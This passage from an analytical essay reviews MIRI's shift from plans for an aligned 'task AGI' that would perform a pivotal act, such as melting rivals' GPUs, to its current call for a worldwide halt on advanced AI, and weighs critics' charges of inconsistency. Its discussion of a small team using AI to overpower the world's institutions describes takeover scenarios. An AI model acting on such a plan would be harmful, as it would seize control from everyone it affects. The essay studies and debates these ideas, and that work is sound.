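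Taylor's memories hold up well where they can be checked. Yudkowsky has since used melting the GPUs as his standard public example of a pivotal act, and MIRI wrote in its 2017 plan that it expected to need AGI to end the danger, as she remembers. That makes her a fairly reliable witness, so it matters that she had worked at MIRI and still couldn't say whether it meant to build the AGI.

The documents are more reliable on dates, but their authors chose what to include. MIRI wrote the 2017 post for donors, and an organization hoping to build an AGI that could overpower every rival would have had good reasons not to say so there. *Six Dimensions* is better evidence on this point because MIRI held it back, and in it Yudkowsky was still setting standards for projects in general. Together with Bensinger's denial, these documents make it more likely than not that by late 2017 MIRI's official plan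 was to help some other developer. They are much weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky hoped to do himself, and they end just before the years in which Habryka thought the plan might have been different.

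## Why MIRI turned to a global halt, and whether that is inconsistent

MIRI usually explained its changes in strategy, so its shift to calling for a global halt is easier to trace than its earlier intentions. It lost hope in its own research, then in anyone solving alignment in time, and in 2023 it found the public more willing to listen than it had expected. Critics have made several complaints about this history, only some of which concern consistency.

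### From research to regrouping

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, written some months before the eight-step plan, reported that its senior staff thought AGI was closer than they had believed. Money and talent were flowing into AI, and leading labs were openly aiming at AGI. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. MIRI was struck by how little conceptual progress AlphaGo had needed, since existing methods had met few obstacles when DeepMind scaled them up. MIRI's researchers disagreed about dates, but together they still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by 2035. They did, however, think an earlier date moderately more likely than they had a year or two before.

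If AGI was near, few important new developers would have time to appear, so the existing ones mattered more. AGI would also be more likely to resemble the machine learning systems of the day. MIRI therefore began exploratory research that it kept private, looked for software engineers to test ideas in code, and aimed its outreach at OpenAI, DeepMind, other safety researchers and funders, but not governments. It was already working on a joint research project with DeepMind.

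MIRI explained its new research in a November 2018 post, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. It called its aim "deconfusion," which meant replacing muddled ideas about AI with ones clear enough to reason with. MIRI also used the post to defend its new secrecy and ask engineers to join.

Two years later Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed," because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI had no replacement ready and spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, debating with other researchers and writing up its views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't "actually see a way out through hard work alone."

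### The call for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions. Governments would track GPUs and limit how many anyone could gather in one place. They would enforce the agreement with force if necessary, including an airstrike on a rogue data center, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers accused him of proposing the use of nuclear weapons, which he had not done. His standard example of a pivotal act had been melting GPUs, which he now wanted governments to control by treaty.

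In January 2024, MIRI announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it now put policy and communications ahead of research, and that its main objective was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments weren't ready to agree, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch," the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

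MIRI gave two reasons in the update. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some at MIRI more than they expected. A fall 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until AGI. MIRI had also become more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky's article had been the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, the heads of the leading labs had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and the U.S. Senate majority leader had asked participants at a Senate forum for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but it knew of no plan with better odds.

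One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She supported a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's real strength and that technical arguments aimed at government scientists and lab leaders would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

A reader questioned the first reason, arguing that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever worked on alignment with ideas of their own, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. The reader noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether until Einstein changed the concepts, and then progress came quickly. This is a fair objection to inferring much from MIRI's own failure, especially since MIRI had kept so much of the failed work secret. It is weaker against the worry about time, because MIRI expected AGI soon, and a breakthrough might come too late even if it came within ten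 years.

MIRI kept these priorities through the end of 2024. MIRI's research scientists predicted in *The Problem* (2025) an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Yudkowsky was still arguing for a worldwide legal ban in 2026. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a reply to him published that April, objects that Congress doesn't reliably pass even popular laws unless members fear losing their seats. It adds that politicians know far less about AI than researchers, who themselves disagree about the danger.

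MIRI intends the halt to be temporary. It wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence, and Soares proposed that researchers work on emulating human brains or enhancing human intelligence during the halt. He and Yudkowsky now think people should become smarter before they attempt alignment at all. The task AGI plan had the opposite order, in which people of ordinary intelligence would first align a limited AI.

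### Forbidding what it once hoped for

MIRI now wants governments to forbid the kind of project it once hoped to carry out, and AI companies defend their work with reasoning much like that behind MIRI's earlier plans. Dario Amodei has said that he wishes there were five to ten years before AGI, but that slowing down is impossible because geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace. Yudkowsky's careful project in 2004 was also in a race, and the 2017 plan needed a careful developer to build AGI first.

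In the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, the researcher who had spent years on task AGI said that no one should build AGI, but that if someone was going to anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. Dai would have been more willing to excuse MIRI if, while pursuing its own plans, it had said that no one should build AGI, but could find no such statement from before its latest change in strategy. Dai also rejected the exception for building an aligned AGI first, because people tend to see themselves as good and careful and others as evil and reckless.

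MIRI's defenders reply that the plan was advice for whoever built AGI. If Bensinger's account is right, this answers the charge for the 2017 plan. The reply can't cover the Friendly AI plan, since Yudkowsky had said that building the AI was MIRI's job. Habryka still gives the same kind of advice. He would like a leading lab trapped in an intense race to try something like a pivotal act, although he thinks it would be "terribly reckless" and that nobody is close to being able to do it with confidence.

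A second reply is that both strategies are meant to end the acute risk period. MIRI described them this way in 2024, writing that it used to have much more hope in using alignment to deal with the spread of AGI than in an international agreement, and that it now saw more chance of a "megaproject" to end the acute risk period. Habryka counts an international ban as a pivotal act, perhaps followed by a program of intelligence enhancement. By MIRI's definition he is right if the ban holds, but a treaty that countries could soon abandon would not count, for the same reason that Yudkowsky wouldn't count bombing the chip factories.

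This shows that MIRI has kept the same goal, but a treaty requires governments to agree, whereas the operators of a task AGI could impose their decision on everyone else. MIRI could therefore still owe an explanation of why it once thought using a task AGI this way was acceptable.

The best defense of MIRI is that it always made building AGI conditional on solving alignment. MIRI didn't solve it and has built no AGI, and it now asks the labs to follow the same rule. Amodei, by contrast, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and his company continues to build more capable systems. A group can consistently hold that nobody may build AGI until someone knows how to align it, while hoping to be the first to find out how.

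The difficulty is who decides when the problem is solved. Dai once asked Yudkowsky how a team would catch his mistakes if he were its only philosopher, and concluded that Yudkowsky would have been willing to launch the AI without anyone of similar ability to check his philosophy. The task AGI researcher thought Yudkowsky had been overconfident about finding a solution, but saw no sign that he would have mistakenly believed he had one. MIRI now wants governments to make this decision because it doesn't trust the labs to. The charge of contradiction fails against the 2017 plan, but the Friendly AI plan did rely on a kind of trust in a small group's judgment that MIRI now refuses to give the labs.

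### An idea MIRI never disowned

Eli Tyre, a longtime LessWrong member, made a different complaint in a 2024 discussion on the site. He accepted that Yudkowsky no longer expected to build the AI himself. But he said that, as far as he knew, MIRI had never said it would be wrong for a small team with an aligned AI to use it to overpower the world's institutions, only that building such an AI was too hard. Tyre expected that if MIRI somehow found itself with an AI it could verify was aligned with humanity's extrapolated wishes, it would turn the AI on.

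Tyre granted that serving everyone's extrapolated wishes is less power-hungry than serving one's own. But he thought this would reassure outsiders about as much as hearing communists say they don't mind who builds the AI so long as it follows Marxist doctrine. Another participant argued that any plan to use AI to stop rivals would look like terrorism at first and might end in insurrection, because a government would surely try to take control of the system.

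Habryka thought judging MIRI by its early plans was like using someone's high-school essays to predict what they would do as president. He believed Yudkowsky would insist on clear public commitments about what the AI could be used for, and would not let its builders simply take over the world. He also noted that Yudkowsky gains no power from a halt. Another participant compared MIRI to a blacksmith who makes a sword for a customer who means to kill the king, and so helps someone else seize power without trying to seize it himself.

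None of these answers is the retraction Tyre was asking for. Habryka was predicting what Yudkowsky would do, and the blacksmith still thinks the sword is worth making. Tyre said he would give up his inference if MIRI had disavowed the idea, but he knew of no disavowal of anything after 2004. MIRI's 2024 update doesn't disavow the idea either. It said that MIRI should drop any old strategy that turns out to be wrong, but it explained that MIRI turned to policy because alignment looked too hard and governments looked more willing.

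In the discussion under that update, a MIRI staff member came close to confirming Tyre's suspicion. The staff member wrote that if AI were easy to use for concrete tasks such as building nanotechnology, the priority would be to use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world. They would not want to reduce that plan's chance of success just to make the United States and European Union more likely to agree to monitor large computing clusters. The task AGI researcher in the 2025 discussion likewise said the plan should probably go ahead, even if it meant burning all the GPUs, provided there was a real solution, repeated checks and a "sane and moral process" for governing its use.

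Tyre's charge still stands, but it doesn't mean that the call for a halt is insincere. Someone can believe that a small group could rightly act for the world in some circumstances and also that no group today is in those circumstances. But MIRI hasn't explained whether it would still want a halt if a lab could show that its AI was aligned. It objects to the labs mainly because they can't show this, and much less because it thinks they have no right to decide for everyone else.

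That also makes the case depend heavily on how hard alignment is. A commenter on MIRI's May 2024 communications strategy argued that Yudkowsky had a poor record here, since he had expected a small group to write AGI from scratch and played down the importance of computing power. The commenter added that language models had turned out to be helpful genies that were easy to make. Dai worried that if alignment research appeared to go well for a few years, MIRI would lose so much credibility that it could no longer warn people about anything else.

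### Research instead of law

The LessWrong user robo, in *Our current big stupid* (2024), criticized people worried about AI for responding to the danger by studying how to build AI, when the obvious step was to ask governments to make dangerous AI illegal. Robo also criticized them for having nothing ready when much of the public turned out to be sympathetic. A commenter who worked on AI policy reported a perception that LessWrong's members preferred to ask "how can me and my smart technical friends save the world" rather than how governments could intervene.

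Part of the reason was cultural. A commenter under *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* argued that LessWrong's norms require people to say what is true even when it does harm socially, while effective politics requires some deception, or at least going along with other people's biases. Others thought a ban was hopeless. In one LessWrong exchange, someone argued that if thirty years and huge sums of money wouldn't solve alignment, passing even a very difficult law must be easy by comparison. Another person suggested first trying to ban gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous), which they thought would be much easier to ban than AGI.

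MIRI answers that circumstances changed. It wrote that an international agreement is obviously hard to enact and enforce, which is why it had put more hope in alignment until recently. The events of 2023 made an agreement look more achievable. This is plausible, since most people had not used a capable AI system in 2015, and it is hard to imagine a Senate leader then asking witnesses for their probability of doom. It also fits Critch's argument that impressive systems would make new regulation possible before anyone reached AGI.

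But MIRI also wrote that the public had been more receptive than it expected, and that ordinary people's first reactions to hearing about the danger were often quite reasonable. This suggests that MIRI had misjudged the public, and it had little evidence to go on because it had mostly spoken to technical audiences. The delay looks worst after 2020. In the discussion of robo's post, one person explained the old priorities by what people believed around 2015, and said everyone was already skeptical about policy then. Another replied that MIRI's leaders had been pessimistic about alignment since 2016, and especially since their research agenda collapsed in 2019. This commenter guessed that by early 2023 Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at about 98 percent even if people tried to solve alignment.

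If those guesses are roughly right, MIRI had little hope in research for several years before it seriously tried the alternative. A campaign in 2020 might have failed, but drafting treaties and getting to know officials takes years, and MIRI could have begun that work before the public was ready. The charge is a good criticism of MIRI's priorities from about 2020, but it isn't evidence of inconsistency, since MIRI thought laws were less promising than research and changed course when it no longer thought so.

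### Dai's case against the old plan

Dai makes a broader criticism of MIRI's judgment, arguing in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the Friendly AI plan was bad on what people knew at the time, even if alignment had turned out to be easy. Dai gives five reasons:

1. MIRI would have relied on its own disputed theory of what morality is.
2. A small team could never have been confident that it had found every hidden safety problem, so the plan was pointless if the team was too careful to launch and reckless if it wasn't.
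3. Success would have given a few people the power to remake or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this power if they had known about the plan, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
5. The plan inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it very hard for people calling for a pause to attract attention and money.

Dai thinks it was lucky that MIRI's ideas fell well short of working, because if they had nearly worked, MIRI itself might well have destroyed the world.

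Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the old plan in a comment he described as a quarter devil's advocacy. He agreed that the first four problems were very serious, but thought that anyone who built superintelligence would face them, including an international project modeled on the physics laboratory CERN. He had understood MIRI to be arguing that its plan was very bad but every other plan was worse. A list of the plan's faults can't refute that argument, so Dai needed to compare the plan with an alternative.

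Dai proposed delaying AI and raising human intelligence first, for example through embryo selection, so that a future generation of geniuses could work on alignment. Byrnes doubted this would help, since today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe, and more of them would probably speed up both. But Soares and Yudkowsky now also want people to become smarter before they attempt alignment. Habryka thinks enhancement looks like a much better bet in hindsight. He gives Dai some credit for seeing this early, but says Yudkowsky had always allowed a substantial chance that Dai was right.

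Byrnes is right about the form of the argument, but the comparison he asked for has become less favorable to MIRI's old plan. Dai's first four reasons remain strong objections to any small group that wants to build superintelligence. They are criticisms of the old plan, so MIRI can accept all four today. Doing so would strengthen its call for a halt, because the last three would still count against the labs even if alignment proved easy.

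The fifth reason has less support. Byrnes distinguished MIRI's plan to build an AI from its efforts to publicize the danger, and doubted that the plan sped up the race. He guessed that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected MIRI to fail and didn't see it as a rival. Dai also suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI had helped stall an early effort to promote intelligence enhancement, but had no direct evidence. The task AGI researcher offered another explanation, which was that people had responded to suggestions to fund such work in recent years by saying MIRI was surely doing it already.

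### Whether MIRI helped start the race

There is better evidence that MIRI's publicity and contacts helped the labs. According to an article that Dai cites, Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky did not yet believe that AI was dangerous when he gave the talk, but he certainly did by the time he made the introduction, about a decade later.

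The blogger Scott Alexander emphasized this in 2026, after Bensinger criticized Anthropic and the donors and activists around it. Alexander held MIRI directly responsible for the present situation because it had introduced DeepMind to its funders, drawn Sam Altman and Elon Musk into AI, and built excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. He supported a pause in theory but feared that MIRI and its allies would use their influence to attack other safety advocates. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, also thought Bensinger's post was badly wrong, but he called Alexander's point about DeepMind and OpenAI "quite unfair."

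Bensinger called the story a myth that spreads because it is funny. He didn't believe that MIRI had on balance brought AGI closer, or that it had done so by much if at all, and said that fear of doing so had constrained everything he had written there. This is evidence of MIRI's intentions, but the introduction to Thiel would have been just as useful to DeepMind whatever they were. Nobody in the dispute showed how much later the race would have begun without MIRI, so the charge that it did serious harm remains unproven.

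Even if the charge is true, it doesn't show that MIRI is inconsistent, because an organization that had helped start a dangerous race would have more reason than most to want it stopped. Bensinger made a related point about the labs. "You can think MIRI is terrible in every way," he wrote, and still think that Anthropic is handling the risk irresponsibly.
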